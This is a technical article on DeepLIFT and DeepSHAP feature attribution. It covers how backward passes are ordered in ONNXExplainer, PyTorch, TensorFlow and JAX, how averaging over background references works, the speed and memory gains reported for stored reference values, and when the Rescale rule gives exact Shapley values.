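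Suppose a program processes a as soon as the direct share arrives from c, and ignores the share that later arrives through b. The attributions are 2 and −1, which sum to 1 instead of 2, so the efficiency check exposes the error.

The check doesn't catch this error if the node has the same value in both runs. A missing share changes the total by that share times Δa, and Δa is then zero. For example, a = x1 − x2 + 1 equals 1 at both the input and the reference. The correct attributions are 2 and −2, and the premature ones are 1 and −1, but both pairs sum to the correct total of zero. It is therefore safer to run the check on many different inputs than on one.

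A program could also process a once for every share that arrives and add up the results at the inputs. This gives the right answer, since each step only multiplies and adds, but the program has to follow every route through the network separately. Each additional skip connection in a row doubles the number of visits. ResNet50, one of the image classifiers that Zhao and colleagues used to test ONNXExplainer, has 16 such connections, so the program would visit each of its earliest layers 2^16 = 65,536 times.

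### Building a backward graph from an exported model

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three widely used neural network libraries, each have a backward engine that handles the ordering. But an exported model file usually contains only the forward operations and the weights, not the engine. In PyTorch, each operation adds its part of the backward graph during the forward pass, so that graph exists only in the running program. Zhao and colleagues explain that the shap library calls the gradient functions of TensorFlow or PyTorch, and that developers cannot save those calls in the file. ONNXExplainer therefore builds a backward graph from the forward one.

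Every operation in an ONNX file lists the names of its inputs and outputs. The parser builds two lookup tables, one from each name to the operation that produces it and one from each name to the operations that use it. When a name appears in both tables, the parser adds an edge from each operation that uses it back to the one that produces it. Each vertex holds an operation, its backward neighbours, the multipliers that have arrived so far, and the number of multipliers to expect. That number is 2 for vertex a in the example, because both b and c use its output. A vertex also records which of its inputs depend on the model's input, so that no multiplier goes back to a constant.

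The expected number should include only operations that lead to the explained output. Suppose the example network had a second output, d = 3·a, and we still explained only c. Three operations would use a, but only two would deliver a share. A program that waited for three would never process a, and x1 and x2 would get no attribution. The printed parser counts every operation that uses a value, so it has this fault unless one of its helper functions, whose code the paper omits, removes side branches. TensorFlow's gradient code avoids the problem by counting only operations on a route between the inputs and the chosen output.

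### ONNXExplainer's algorithm line by line

Zhao and colleagues distinguish four patterns of gradient flow by how many multipliers enter and leave an operation in the backward pass. In the table, *a* is a single matrix multiplication applied to the vector (x1, x2), so it has one outgoing flow.

| Pattern | Step in the backward pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | multiply by the local multiplier | the ReLU b |
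| Many-to-one | add the incoming multipliers, then multiply | the matrix multiplication a |
| One-to-many | multiply, then give each input its part | the addition c |
| Many-to-many | add, multiply, then give each input its part | an addition whose result two operations use |

In slightly condensed form, ONNXExplainer's algorithm is:

```
1  put the operation that produces the output on an empty stack; mark it visited
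2  define the output difference y(input) − y(reference) as the quantity to explain
3  while the stack is not empty:
4      take the top operation C off the stack
5      work out C's outgoing multipliers; append the operations that compute them to L
6      for each operation W that feeds C:
7          if W is unvisited and has received all its flows:
8              put W on the stack; mark it visited
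9  return L
```

In line 2, the pass should start from the derivative of the output difference with respect to the output, which is 1. Starting from the difference itself, which is 2 in the example, would double every attribution.

Line 5 of the printed pseudocode keeps the incoming multiplier in a single variable, which the next operation would overwrite in a branching graph. In the parser, each vertex has its own list of incoming multipliers, which avoids this problem.

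The list L contains operations, not numbers. ONNXExplainer runs the search once, when it builds the model that will produce explanations. After that, only the operations in L run on new data, so the search adds nothing to the time each explanation takes.

For the skip-connection network, the loop takes three steps:

| Step | Operation | Its multiplier | Passed back | Flows received by a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
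| 1 | c | 1 | 1 to a, 1 to b | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | b | 1 | 1 to a | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | a | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 to x1, −2 to x2 | |

After step 1, b goes on the stack but a does not, because one of its flows is still missing.

If line 7 checked only whether W was unvisited, both a and b would go on the stack at step 1, and the result would depend on the order of the operands in the addition. With c = a + b, the program pushes a and then b, so it processes b first and gets the correct result, (4, −2), by luck. With c = b + a, it processes a first and gets (2, −1). A developer who tested only one form could easily miss the bug.

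### From depth-first search to topological order

With the full test in line 7, an operation goes on the stack only after the program has processed everything that uses its result. The visiting order is therefore a reverse topological order. The search also reaches every operation that leads to the output, provided the expected counts are right. If it missed one, it must also have missed one of the operations that use its result, and so on. Since the graph has no loops, this chain would have to end at the output, which the program visits first. The "visited" mark is redundant, because an operation's last flow arrives only once.

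This is essentially Arthur Kahn's 1962 algorithm applied to the reversed graph. Kahn's algorithm counts each item's unprocessed predecessors and keeps a pool of items whose count is zero. It repeatedly takes an item from the pool and lowers the counts of the items that follow it. ONNXExplainer counts up to an expected number instead of down to zero, and its pool is a stack.

Zhao and colleagues call their procedure a depth-first search, and its stack does tend to make it finish one branch before starting another. But a textbook depth-first search enters a node the first time it reaches it. To produce a topological order, it has to record each node only after finishing everything reachable from that node, and then reverse the list. Both this method and Kahn's take time proportional to the number of operations plus the number of connections. Kahn's method works with any kind of pool, so replacing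 the stack with a queue would change the attributions only by rounding error.

ONNXExplainer probably didn't need a search. The ONNX standard requires a file to list its operations in topological order, so a program could read the list backwards and skip any operation that has received no multiplier. This would also handle side branches such as d = 3·a, without keeping counts that could be wrong.

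### How PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX order the pass

PyTorch works out the order each time a user requests gradients. According to PyTorch (2022), its engine first walks the backward graph from the output and counts the edges that arrive at each node. It then runs a node, adds the results to the input buffers of the next nodes and lowers their counts. When a node's count reaches zero, it goes into a queue of ready nodes. The buffer adds the gradients as the skip connection requires.

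PyTorch's autograd engine uses one thread per device, so a machine with several GPUs can process several branches of the graph at once. *How to read the autograd codebase* explains that on a single device, sequence numbers on the nodes make the order the same in every run. With several devices the order may vary, but the dependency counts still prevent a node from running before the nodes it depends on.

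PyTorch also gives each node a topological number, the length of the longest path from that node to any leaf of the graph. If node p has a lower number than node q, no path leads from p to q. When a user wants gradients for only some inputs, the engine can use these numbers to skip branches that cannot reach those inputs.

TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* describes a simpler scheme, in which the library records operations on a "tape" and then goes through them in reverse. The source code is closer to ONNXExplainer's algorithm. In an older version of the tape code, TensorFlow counts how often each value serves as an input and keeps a stack of operations whose gradients are complete. It also counts how many of each operation's outputs still need gradients, since an operation can have several outputs. TensorFlow's older graph mode, which builds the whole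 computation before running it, uses similar counts with a first-in, first-out queue. A comment in that code describes visiting operations in reverse order of their ID numbers, but the loop below it uses the counts.

JAX fixes the order before the backward pass begins. It traces a function into a list of equations, which is a topological sort of the graph, according to the JAX tutorial that builds a small version of the library. The tutorial's backward pass loops over this list in reverse and adds each new share to the variable's running total. JAX's production code has the same loop. In the example, the equation for c comes last, so the loop starts there and gives 1 to both a and b. The equation for b then adds 1 to a, so a's total of 2 is complete when the loop reaches the equation for a.

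*Decomposing reverse-mode automatic differentiation* (2021) explains that the list JAX reverses is a linear program. JAX first computes and stores everything that depends only on the actual values. The remaining linear program maps small changes in the inputs to small changes in the output, and running it backward is equivalent to transposing a matrix.

| Software | How it ensures complete sums | When it fixes the order |
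|---|---|---|
| ONNXExplainer | expected number of flows, stack | when it builds the model |
| PyTorch | edge counts, priority queue | at each backward call |
| TensorFlow tape | usage counts, stack | at each gradient call |
| TensorFlow graph mode | pending counts, first-in, first-out queue | when it builds the gradient graph |
| JAX | reversed list of equations | when it traces the function |

### Replacing derivatives inside an existing engine

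These engines already handle ordering and addition, so an attribution tool only has to replace the local derivatives of nonlinear operations. In PyTorch it can do this with a backward hook, a function that the engine calls when the gradients for a module (a layer or other building block of the network) are ready. According to Deepchecks' *MnistModel.register_full_backward_hook*, which reproduces PyTorch's documentation, the hook can return a new gradient for the module's input, which the engine uses in the rest of the backward pass.

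The DeepLIFT code in PyHealth, a library for health-care models, shows the basic method. When the network runs on the reference, a hook stores each activation function's input and output. When it runs on the actual input, the hook registers a backward hook that replaces the activation's derivative with the Rescale multiplier. In the worked network, the backward hook on the outer ReLU would return 0.75 instead of 1, and the engine would otherwise backpropagate as usual. PyHealth uses ordinary gradients for all other operations, which is correct for linear layers but can break efficiency for nonlinear ones.

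Captum, a PyTorch attribution library from Meta, puts the input and its reference through the network in one batch, so every stored activation contains both values. Its code tests the absolute size of the input difference before dividing, a test missing from Zhao and colleagues' printed formula. Module hooks miss direct function calls such as `torch.exp(x)`, because no module surrounds the call. Captum therefore replaces many such calls with special functions that return the normal forward value but use the DeepLIFT multiplier in the backward pass.

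A tool also has to remove its hooks afterwards, since they would corrupt any later gradient computation, including training. Captum removes them automatically and prints a warning that its hooks are temporary. The warning appears in *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the genomics library tangermeme.

TensorFlow has a registry that maps each type of operation to a gradient function. The SHAP library's TensorFlow code records each operation under a new name that starts with "shap_", so TensorFlow finds SHAP's replacement instead of the ordinary gradient. Looking up a row in a table requires another change, because the row's index is an integer and TensorFlow normally drops integer inputs from the backward pass. The SHAP code temporarily labels the index as floating-point to keep it in the pass.

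Overriding a derivative is also standard practice outside attribution. TensorFlow's documentation gives the example of log(1 + eˣ), whose automatic gradient at x = 100 is "not a number" because eˣ overflows. A hand-written gradient gives the correct value. JAX also accepts a custom gradient, defined by two functions. The first computes the output and saves selected values, and the second uses those values in the backward pass. For the Rescale rule, the saved values would be the unit's inputs and outputs in both runs.

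### How order affects memory

PyTorch saves intermediate values during the forward pass (Red Hat Developer, 2026). Values from the earliest layers stay in memory longest because the backward pass reaches them last. The total memory used by saved values is near its peak when the backward pass begins. PyTorch releases a node's saved values as soon as the backward pass has processed that node, unless the user asks to keep them. A user who wants attributions for several class scores from one forward pass has to keep them until the last backward pass. TensorFlow offers a "persistent" tape for the same purpose.

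Attribution needs fewer saved values than training. Training a linear layer requires its input from the forward pass to update the weights, but attribution requires only the weights, which serve as the layer's multipliers. For a Rescale unit, a program that runs the input and the reference together can compute the ratio during the forward pass and save only that number.

Incomplete sums take up memory too. If many later layers use one value, a program that waits until the end to add their shares must store one share per layer. PyTorch and JAX add each share as it arrives, so they hold only one running total. TensorFlow's graph mode stores the shares separately by default and has an experimental option to add them in pairs, which may be slower but can free memory earlier. Its tape code adds the shares early once a value has more than four of them and they take up more than 128 megabytes.

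The choice between a stack and a queue can also affect memory use. Suppose the output is the sum of 1,024 branches, added in pairs. With a queue, the traversal goes through the tree of additions level by level and ends up holding 1,024 multipliers at once, while with a stack it follows one branch at a time and holds about a dozen.

Recomputing values saves more memory. In a chain of 100 layers, a program can store every tenth value, discard the rest, and rerun each stretch of ten layers from its stored starting value when the backward pass reaches it. The program then holds about 20 values at a time instead of 100, but does roughly one extra forward pass. For DeepLIFT, it has to rerun each stretch for both the input and the reference. *Composing Automatic Differentiation with Custom Derivatives of Higher-Order Functions* (2024) mentions a recursive version, which applies the same idea within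 each stretch. It also mentions reversible computing, which needs no storage because it recovers each operation's input from its output. This limits the network to reversible operations, which excludes ReLU because it turns every negative number into zero.

Exported models make these savings harder to achieve. Zhao and colleagues note that their backward pass may need more memory than SHAP's in practice, because users cannot access the intermediate values that a training library saves to compute its own gradients.

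## How many references are handled without recomputing the network each time?

The backward pass described so far compares an input with one reference. A marginal Shapley value requires comparing it with every member of a background set, which often has 100 or 1,000 members. A program can run the one-reference method on each member and average the results, but the simplest implementation repeatedly runs the explained input and the references through the same network.

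### Averaging the attributions, not the references

Suppose the background set has B references, and write v_b(S) for the output when the absent features take their values from reference b. The marginal game is the mean of these B games. Putting that mean into the Shapley formula, with w(S) for the weight of coalition S, gives

```
φ_i = Σ_S w(S) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
    = Σ_S w(S) · (1/B) Σ_b [ v_b(S ∪ {i}) − v_b(S) ]
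    = (1/B) Σ_b  Σ_S w(S) · [ v_b(S ∪ {i}) − v_b(S) ]
    = (1/B) Σ_b  (Shapley value of i against reference b)
```

We can swap the two sums because the weights don't depend on the reference. Chen and colleagues use this identity to justify running DeepLIFT once per reference. The identity is exact, so any error comes from the single-reference attributions or from using a sample of references instead of all the data.

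Averaging the references first and running the method once would take less computation, but it generally gives the wrong attributions for a nonlinear model. It works for a linear model because each attribution is a weight times (x_i − r_i), so averaging over references only replaces r_i with its mean. One nonlinear example is y = ReLU(x) at x = 1, with references −1 and 1. With the reference −1, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the attribution is 1. The output doesn't change with the reference 1, so that attribution is 0. The correct attribution is the average of the two, 0.5, which is also the output minus the mean output over the background set. But the mean reference is 0, which gives an attribution of 1.

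In the worked network, the shortcut changes both the total and the split. The table explains the input (1, 1) against a background set of (0, 0) and (1, 0):

| Calculation | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, reference (0, 0) | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Exact, reference (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average of the two: marginal Shapley values | 0.625 | −0.75 | −0.125 |
| Exact, mean reference (0.5, 0) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0 |
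| Rescale, averaged over the two references | 0.75 | −0.875 | −0.125 |

Averaging the Rescale attributions over the references gives the correct total but divides it incorrectly between the features. In this example, Rescale is exact for the reference (1, 0) and off by 0.25 per feature for (0, 0), so the average is off by 0.125 per feature. Using more references does not remove this kind of error.

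A program must also multiply each reference's multipliers by that reference's own input differences before averaging across references. For example, the Rescale multipliers are (1.5, −0.75) against (0, 0) and (2, −1) against (1, 0). Multiplying their mean by the mean input difference, (0.5, 1), gives (0.875, −0.875), which has the wrong sum.

### Two methods called DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee described DeepSHAP only briefly in 2017. According to Chen and colleagues, that version was DeepLIFT with the mean of the background samples as its single reference, the shortcut shown above to fail. Their workshop paper *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) corrected this by averaging attributions over a background set. The SHAP library now does the same, and its project page lists the use of many background samples as a difference from the original DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues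 had already suggested averaging over several references as a heuristic, and the decomposition gave a reason for it.

Chen and colleagues compared using one black image as the reference with using 1,000 random training images. Their model was a convolutional network with 75.56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They grouped each image's pixels by brightness and added up the absolute attributions in each group. Dark pixels got little credit with the black reference and more with the random images.

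DeepLIFT gives a black pixel zero attribution when the reference is also black, however the network uses that pixel, because its final step multiplies by the difference between input and reference, x_i − r_i. Exact single-reference Shapley values also give such a pixel zero attribution. Chen and colleagues found the same bias in IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and in integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the reference to the input.

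However, the comparison changed both the number of references and their content, using more references and none of them black. A single random photograph would also have given dark pixels some credit, though the result would have depended on the photograph. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using black references than for using 1,000 references.

### How many references, and which ones

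SHAP's documentation recommends 100 or 1,000 random background samples and notes that computation grows in proportion to their number. With N samples, the variance of the estimate falls as 1/N and its standard error as 1/√N, but the documentation gives 1/√N as the rate for the variance.

In the ReLU example, suppose the references −1 and 1 are equally common in the data and a program draws them at random. Each draw gives an attribution of 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is about 0.08 with 40 references, 0.05 with 100 and 0.016 with 1,000, so ten times the computation reduces the error by a factor of about three.

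The number of references needed depends on the model and the data. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the explanation with fresh samples and checking that the attributions stay the same. In their tests, 1,000 references gave consistent results, though they used 100 in their home-loan experiment.

Some users choose fewer references. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, explained a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. For DeepSHAP's background set, they drew 40 training samples at random in each of five cross-validation folds, and they explained 4,000 test samples. They chose 40 as a compromise, since a smaller set might give unstable estimates and the full training data would take too much computation. They tested no other size, so it is unclear whether 40 was enough.

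The references can come from only part of the dataset. For medical data, Chen and colleagues propose clustering the training data by a few meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age and gender, and using the cluster nearest to the person whose prediction is being explained as the background set. They formed eight clusters in their mortality data and explained predictions for men aged 62 to 75, once against the general population and once against other older men. They then replaced features with the older men's average values, starting with the features that had the largest attributions. In this test, the attributions computed against older men identified the influential features much better.

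The test's design partly guarantees this result, because it replaced features with values from the same group used as the background set. But the result still confirms that the background set has to match the question being asked.

### Where the repeated work comes from

In an older version of SHAP, *deep_tf.py* handles B references by making B copies of the explained input, placing the B references after them, and running all 2B rows through the network together. Every nonlinear operation needs its value for both the input and the reference, so it can split its rows into two halves and subtract one from the other.

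The backward pass also processes 2B rows. The multipliers in the two halves are practically the same, and the code uses only the references' half.

The code also repeats work across explanations. When a user sets up the explainer, the code runs all the references through the network once to find their mean output, which it needs for the efficiency check. It keeps the mean but discards the intermediate values, then runs the same references again for each class score of every input it explains. Explaining ten class scores of one image with 100 references means running 2,000 rows through the network, because each reference is accompanied by a copy of the image.

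Captum, which Šarčević and Frid used, also repeats the explained input once per reference. Explaining a single output for their 4,000 samples, with 40 references each, would require passing 320,000 rows forward through the network. But these rows contain only 4,200 different inputs: the 4,000 samples and 200 references, 40 in each of the five folds.

### Storing the references' intermediate values

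In ONNXExplainer, Zhao and colleagues run the references forward through the network only once, when they build the explaining model, and store the values that the nonlinear operations will need. Linear operations need no stored reference values, because their multipliers are their weights. When a new input arrives, the program runs it forward once and uses broadcasting to compare each of its values with all B stored ones.

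In the worked network with references (0, 0) and (1, 0), the stored inputs of the outer ReLU are −0.25 and 1.75, and its stored outputs are 0 and 1.75. For the explained input (1, 1), the ReLU's input and output are both 0.75. Subtracting the stored values gives input and output differences of (1, 0.75) for the first reference and (−1, −1) for the second. Dividing each output difference by its input difference gives the multipliers 0.75 and 1. Explaining another input would require a forward pass for that input, but not for the references.

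Zhao and colleagues illustrate the savings with a network of two operations, a matrix multiplication (MatMul) followed by a sigmoid. The input X has 32 features, the output is one number, and there are five references, R. The table gives the size of the data at each step:

| Step | SHAP | ONNXExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| MatMul, forward | 10 × 32 to 10 × 1 | 1 × 32 to 1 × 1 |
| Sigmoid, forward | 10 values | 1 value |
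| Differences for the sigmoid's multiplier | split 10 rows, subtract, copy the result back to 10 rows | subtract 5 stored values from 1 new value |
| MatMul, backward | 10 × 1 to 10 × 32 | 5 × 1 to 5 × 32 |
| Multiply by X − R and average | 5 × 32 to 1 × 32 | 5 × 32 to 1 × 32 |

SHAP's two matrix steps take 320 multiplications each, or 640 in total. ONNXExplainer takes 32 in the forward step and 160 in the backward step, or 192 in total. It also precomputes the sigmoid's ordinary derivative at each reference, for use when a difference is too small to divide by.

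The backward pass must still run once for each of the B references. The sigmoid has a different multiplier for each reference, and in a deep network such differences occur at every nonlinear unit and change the multipliers of the layers before it. The last step also needs each reference's own input differences. Storing values therefore reduces the work per reference, but the total still grows in proportion to B.

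This limits the possible saving. A backward pass through a linear layer takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If passing one row through the network in one direction counts as one unit, SHAP uses 4B units per explanation and ONNXExplainer uses B + 1. The ratio is 3.3 for the five references in the example and approaches 4 as the background set grows.

The stored values are valid only for one set of weights and one background set, so the program has to recompute them if either changes. With Chen and colleagues' eight clusters, it could store eight sets of values and choose one for each person.

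### Measured speed

Zhao and colleagues tested four image classifiers on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. VGG19 is a plain chain of layers with 143.7 million parameters. ResNet50 (25.6 million parameters) and DenseNet201 (20.2 million) have many skip connections. EfficientNetB0, a compact network for mobile devices, has 5.3 million parameters.

They also added the same stored-value scheme to TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of SHAP. This makes the test fairer because each scheme has a counterpart in the same framework. For every setting, they computed attributions for 100 images, timed the first separately because software often starts slowly, and averaged the times for the other 99. One machine had a 32-core processor, and another had a V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

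Storing the reference values made explanations on the CPU faster for every network in every framework, with the smallest gains in PyTorch. Average times on the GPU also fell in most settings. Zhao and colleagues report that the exception was the first image for ResNet50 in TensorFlow, which sometimes took slightly longer. TensorFlow needed hundreds of seconds for the first image with every network, so a service that uses it would have to warm up before taking requests.

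The largest reported improvement in latency is 500%, which would make an explanation five or six times as fast, depending on how one reads the percentage. This is more than the fourfold reduction in arithmetic. The additional speedup presumably comes from reducing work that the arithmetic count leaves out, such as copying and splitting large arrays.

In half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, some ONNX runs showed sudden jumps in latency. The jumps occurred with and without stored values, and also on a second machine, though at different numbers of references. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the cause. The tests used TensorFlow 1.15 and PyTorch 1.13, both now old, so the exact times may differ on current software.

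### Measured memory

The same team measured memory use by finding the largest number of references that fit on the V100. The table gives this number for single precision (32 bits), first with stored reference values and then without. For TensorFlow and PyTorch, the figures without stored values are for SHAP itself.

| Network | ONNX | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 86 / 61 | 79 / 76 | 97 / 72 |
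| ResNet50 | 182 / 130 | 157 / 81 | 112 / 107 |
| DenseNet201 | 78 / 47 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 49 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 166 / 68 | 154 / 78 | 114 / 89 |

For ResNet50, ONNXExplainer could fit 182 references and SHAP in TensorFlow could fit 81. Both the change of framework and the stored values contributed to this difference. Without stored values, ONNX could still fit 130 references, so the change of framework accounts for a factor of 1.6 and storing the values for a factor of 1.4.

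Within a single framework, the gain ranges from almost nothing (VGG19 in TensorFlow, ResNet50 in PyTorch) to a factor of 2.4 (EfficientNetB0 in ONNX). In half precision, VGG19 in TensorFlow handled 149 references with stored values and 150 without. Gains of this size are plausible because the forward pass needs only one row instead of 2B, but the stored values for B references and the backward pass still take up memory.

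Zhao and colleagues argue that using more references makes explanations more accurate. Their benchmark could not test this because every reference was an all-zero image, and adding identical references increases the computation without changing the average. Using zeros doesn't affect the time and memory measurements, because a row of zeros takes as much computation as any other row.

GPU memory doesn't limit the size of the background set either, because a program can process the references in batches and combine the averages. The most references that fitted in memory in any test was 362, well short of 1,000. The genomics library tangermeme uses batches when the references don't fit in memory, according to its *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*. Fitting more references at once mainly reduces the number of batches.

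### Do the faster attributions agree with SHAP's?

Storing values instead of recomputing them should not change the attributions, apart from rounding. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of attributions for 500 images, with its tolerance of about one part in 100,000, included a direct test of this:

| Comparison | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet201 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNXExplainer and SHAP in TensorFlow | 99.5% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 82.6% |
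| TensorFlow with stored values and SHAP in TensorFlow | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 87.9% |
| ONNX with and without stored values | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.0% |

The last row shows the effect of storing the values alone, and at least 98.7% of the attributions in it match. The lower agreement for EfficientNetB0 therefore probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the two programs implement one of its operations. The match rate also doesn't measure how far apart the mismatched values are. The tolerance is strict, so many of the 17.4% that failed for EfficientNetB0 may still agree to three or four digits.

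Zhao and colleagues also asked users to compare the attributions by eye. They showed users 100 images, ten from each of ten classes, each beside pictures of ONNXExplainer's and SHAP's attributions in random order. Users judged the two equally good in 99.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the network, and preferred ONNXExplainer's in the rest. The paper does not give the number of users.

Both tests measure agreement with another approximation, not with exact Shapley values. For the worked network and the reference (0, 0), two correct implementations of Rescale would both return 1.5 and −0.75, and people would find their pictures identical, but the exact values are 1.25 and −0.5. The tests are good evidence that ONNXExplainer reproduces SHAP's results, but they don't measure how accurate those results are.

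### Have other tools removed the repetition?

SHAP and Captum do not appear to have adopted stored reference values. SHAP's current documentation still describes going through the background samples for each explained input. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list rewritten native code and newer minimum versions of other packages as the highlights of version 0.52.0 (May 2026). Captum's code from mid-2026 still runs a copy of each input for every reference and does not store reference values. tangermeme bases its implementation on Captum's.

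plexusone's *DeepSHAP*, a library for the Go programming language, lists computing the reference activations as a separate step, at which a program could store them for reuse. Its listed computation time is proportional to the number of background samples, which would be true with or without storage, so this doesn't show whether the library stores them.

Uptake may have been slow partly because some tools let the references change with each input. SHAP's older TensorFlow code lets a user supply a function that generates a new background set for each explained input, and tangermeme accepts different references for each DNA sequence. A program cannot compute those references' values in advance, but it could still run the explained input only once, which would reduce the forward pass for B references from 2B rows to B + 1.

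## When does the result equal the Shapley value?

Whether the Rescale rule returns exact Shapley values depends on the network, the input and the reference. Marginal Shapley values are averages of single-reference Shapley values, so it is enough to consider one reference at a time.

### Cases where the Rescale rule is exact

The simplest case is an input that differs from the reference in only one feature. Both methods assign zero to the unchanged features, so by efficiency the remaining feature gets the whole change in output. This is why Rescale was exact for the worked network with the reference (1, 0).

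Rescale is also exact for a linear model, f(x) = b + Σ w_i·x_i. Adding feature i to any coalition changes the output by w_i·(x_i − r_i), so the average over coalitions, the Shapley value, is also w_i·(x_i − r_i). The backward pass gives the same value because the multipliers of linear operations are their weights. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, proved that several simpler methods, including gradient times input and setting one feature at a time to zero, are also exact for a linear model when the reference is all zeros. Comparing these methods on a linear model therefore can't show which is better.

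The result also equals the Shapley value for some nonlinear networks, such as those that output a sum g₁(x₁) + … + g_n(x_n) and compute each function in its own branch. Adding feature i to any coalition changes the output by g_i(x_i) − g_i(r_i), so its Shapley value is that change. In the backward pass, the attributions within a branch must sum to the change in that branch's output, and each branch has only one feature, so feature i receives the same amount. The functions can be arbitrarily complicated, but the effect of one feature cannot depend on another.

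For a ReLU network, Rescale gives the exact Shapley values if each unit is either on (passes its input through) for all coalitions or off (outputs zero) for all of them. The network then computes the same linear function on all 2^n mixed inputs, so its Shapley values are that function's slopes times the input differences. The Rescale multiplier is 1 for a unit that stays on and 0 for a unit that stays off, so the backward pass gives the same slopes.

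Checking only the input and the reference is not enough, because a ReLU can receive a negative value when only some of the features are present. For example, when ReLU(2·x1 − x2) is explained at (1, 1) against (0, 0), the unit receives 1 and 0 at these two points, but −1 when only x2 is present.

The full check doesn't require running every coalition. The input to a first-layer unit is lowest when only the features that lower it are present, and highest when only the features that raise it are present. If both values are on the same side of zero, the unit never switches. If no first-layer unit switches, the second layer's inputs are also linear in the features, so the same test works there, and so on through the later layers. A large trained network will probably fail the test, because one switching unit is enough to fail it.

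Exact methods can use the same fact one group of coalitions at a time. To find the Shapley value of feature i, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues starts with all coalitions of the other features in one group and bounds feature i's marginal contribution over that group. If the upper and lower bounds differ, it picks another feature and splits the group into coalitions with and without it. Once the network is linear over a group, the marginal contribution is constant there and the bounds meet. A group in which s features are fixed, r of them as present, has a total Shapley weight of 1/((s + 1)·C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s, so the algorithm never has to list the group's members. For a linear model it finishes without splitting, but in the worst case it has to split until each group contains a single coalition.

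### Errors within a single unit

For ReLU(2·x1 − x2) at (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), Rescale gives attributions of (2, −1), while the exact Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5). The ReLU's input and output both rise by 1 from the reference to (1, 1), so Rescale uses a multiplier of 1 and assigns x2 the full −1. The Shapley value instead averages x2's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can change from their reference values. x2 contributes −1 if it changes after x1, but 0 if it changes first, because the ReLU's output stays at zero. The average is −0.5.

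RevealCancel is exact for this unit because only x1 raises the unit's input and only x2 lowers it, so the rule's two players are the two features. It isn't exact for every unit with two inputs. In ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), both features raise the input, so RevealCancel puts them in one group and gives the same result as Rescale, (1.33, 0.67). The exact values are (1.5, 0.5), because only x1 can turn the unit on by itself.

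Chen and colleagues interpret Rescale as an approximation that treats a unit's inputs as one group, and RevealCancel as one that treats them as two. With one group, the exact Shapley value is the unit's change in output, and dividing it in proportion to the inputs' contributions gives the Rescale rule. The workshop version of that work, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), describes Rescale as an exact explanation of the activation function alone, and RevealCancel as an exact explanation of the activation function together with a division of its inputs into positive and negative parts.

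A unit with three inputs shows the effect of adding groups. The table explains ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) at (1, 1, 1) against a reference of zeros:

| Grouping | x1 | x2 | x3 | Evaluations of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group (Rescale) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Two groups, by sign (RevealCancel) | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Three groups, one feature each (exact) | 0.833 | 0.833 | −0.667 | 8 |

RevealCancel halves the error here, and giving each feature its own group removes it. But computing exact values for K groups takes 2^K evaluations of the unit, one for each combination of present and absent groups. A unit with 100 inputs would need 1,024 evaluations for ten groups and about 10^30 for 100 groups, and the program would have to repeat this for every unit in the network. Chen and colleagues point out that splitting the contributions at a threshold other than zero gives a variant of the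 rule that takes the same amount of computation.

### Why the chain rule fails

The attributions for the whole network can be inexact even when the Shapley values for every unit are exact. In the worked network, let h be the output of the inner ReLU. The exact Shapley values of x1 and x2 for h are 1.5 and −0.5. The rest of the network, ReLU(h − 0.25), has h as its only input, so h gets the whole change in output, 0.75. Since h changes by 1, its multiplier is also 0.75. The chain rule multiplies the two values for h by 0.75, which gives (1.125, −0.375), but the exact Shapley values for the whole network are (1.25, −0.5).

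The table follows h and the output y through both orders:

| Step | Change in h | Change in y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 arrives first | 2 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| x2 arrives second | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 arrives first | 0 | 0 | none |
| x1 arrives second | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Shapley value of x1 is the average of its two changes in y, (1.75 + 0.75)/2 = 1.25. The chain rule averages its two changes in h, which gives 1.5, and then multiplies by 0.75, the ratio of the change in y to the change in h between the reference and the full input. The result is 1.125. The ratio is different at other steps because the outer ReLU blocks the first 0.25 of h and passes on everything above it, so the same change in h changes y more when h is already high.

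If all the later operations are linear, the ratio is the same at every step and the chain rule holds. A network with one hidden layer and a linear output therefore has exact attributions whenever the values for each hidden unit are exact. Similarly, Marzouk and colleagues prove that single-reference Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for tree ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, as in regression, but that computing them is NP-hard for ensembles that classify by a vote, because the trees' exact values are no longer usable once a threshold is applied to the sum.

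In their 2017 description of DeepSHAP, Lundberg and Lee use the chain rule to combine Shapley values for small components into values for the whole network, and they call the last step a linear approximation. Ancona and colleagues state that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. In their survey, Chen and colleagues give both the chain rule and the approximations within layers as reasons why DeepLIFT's estimates are biased. Bias here means an error that more computation doesn't average away, unlike the noise in a sampling method.

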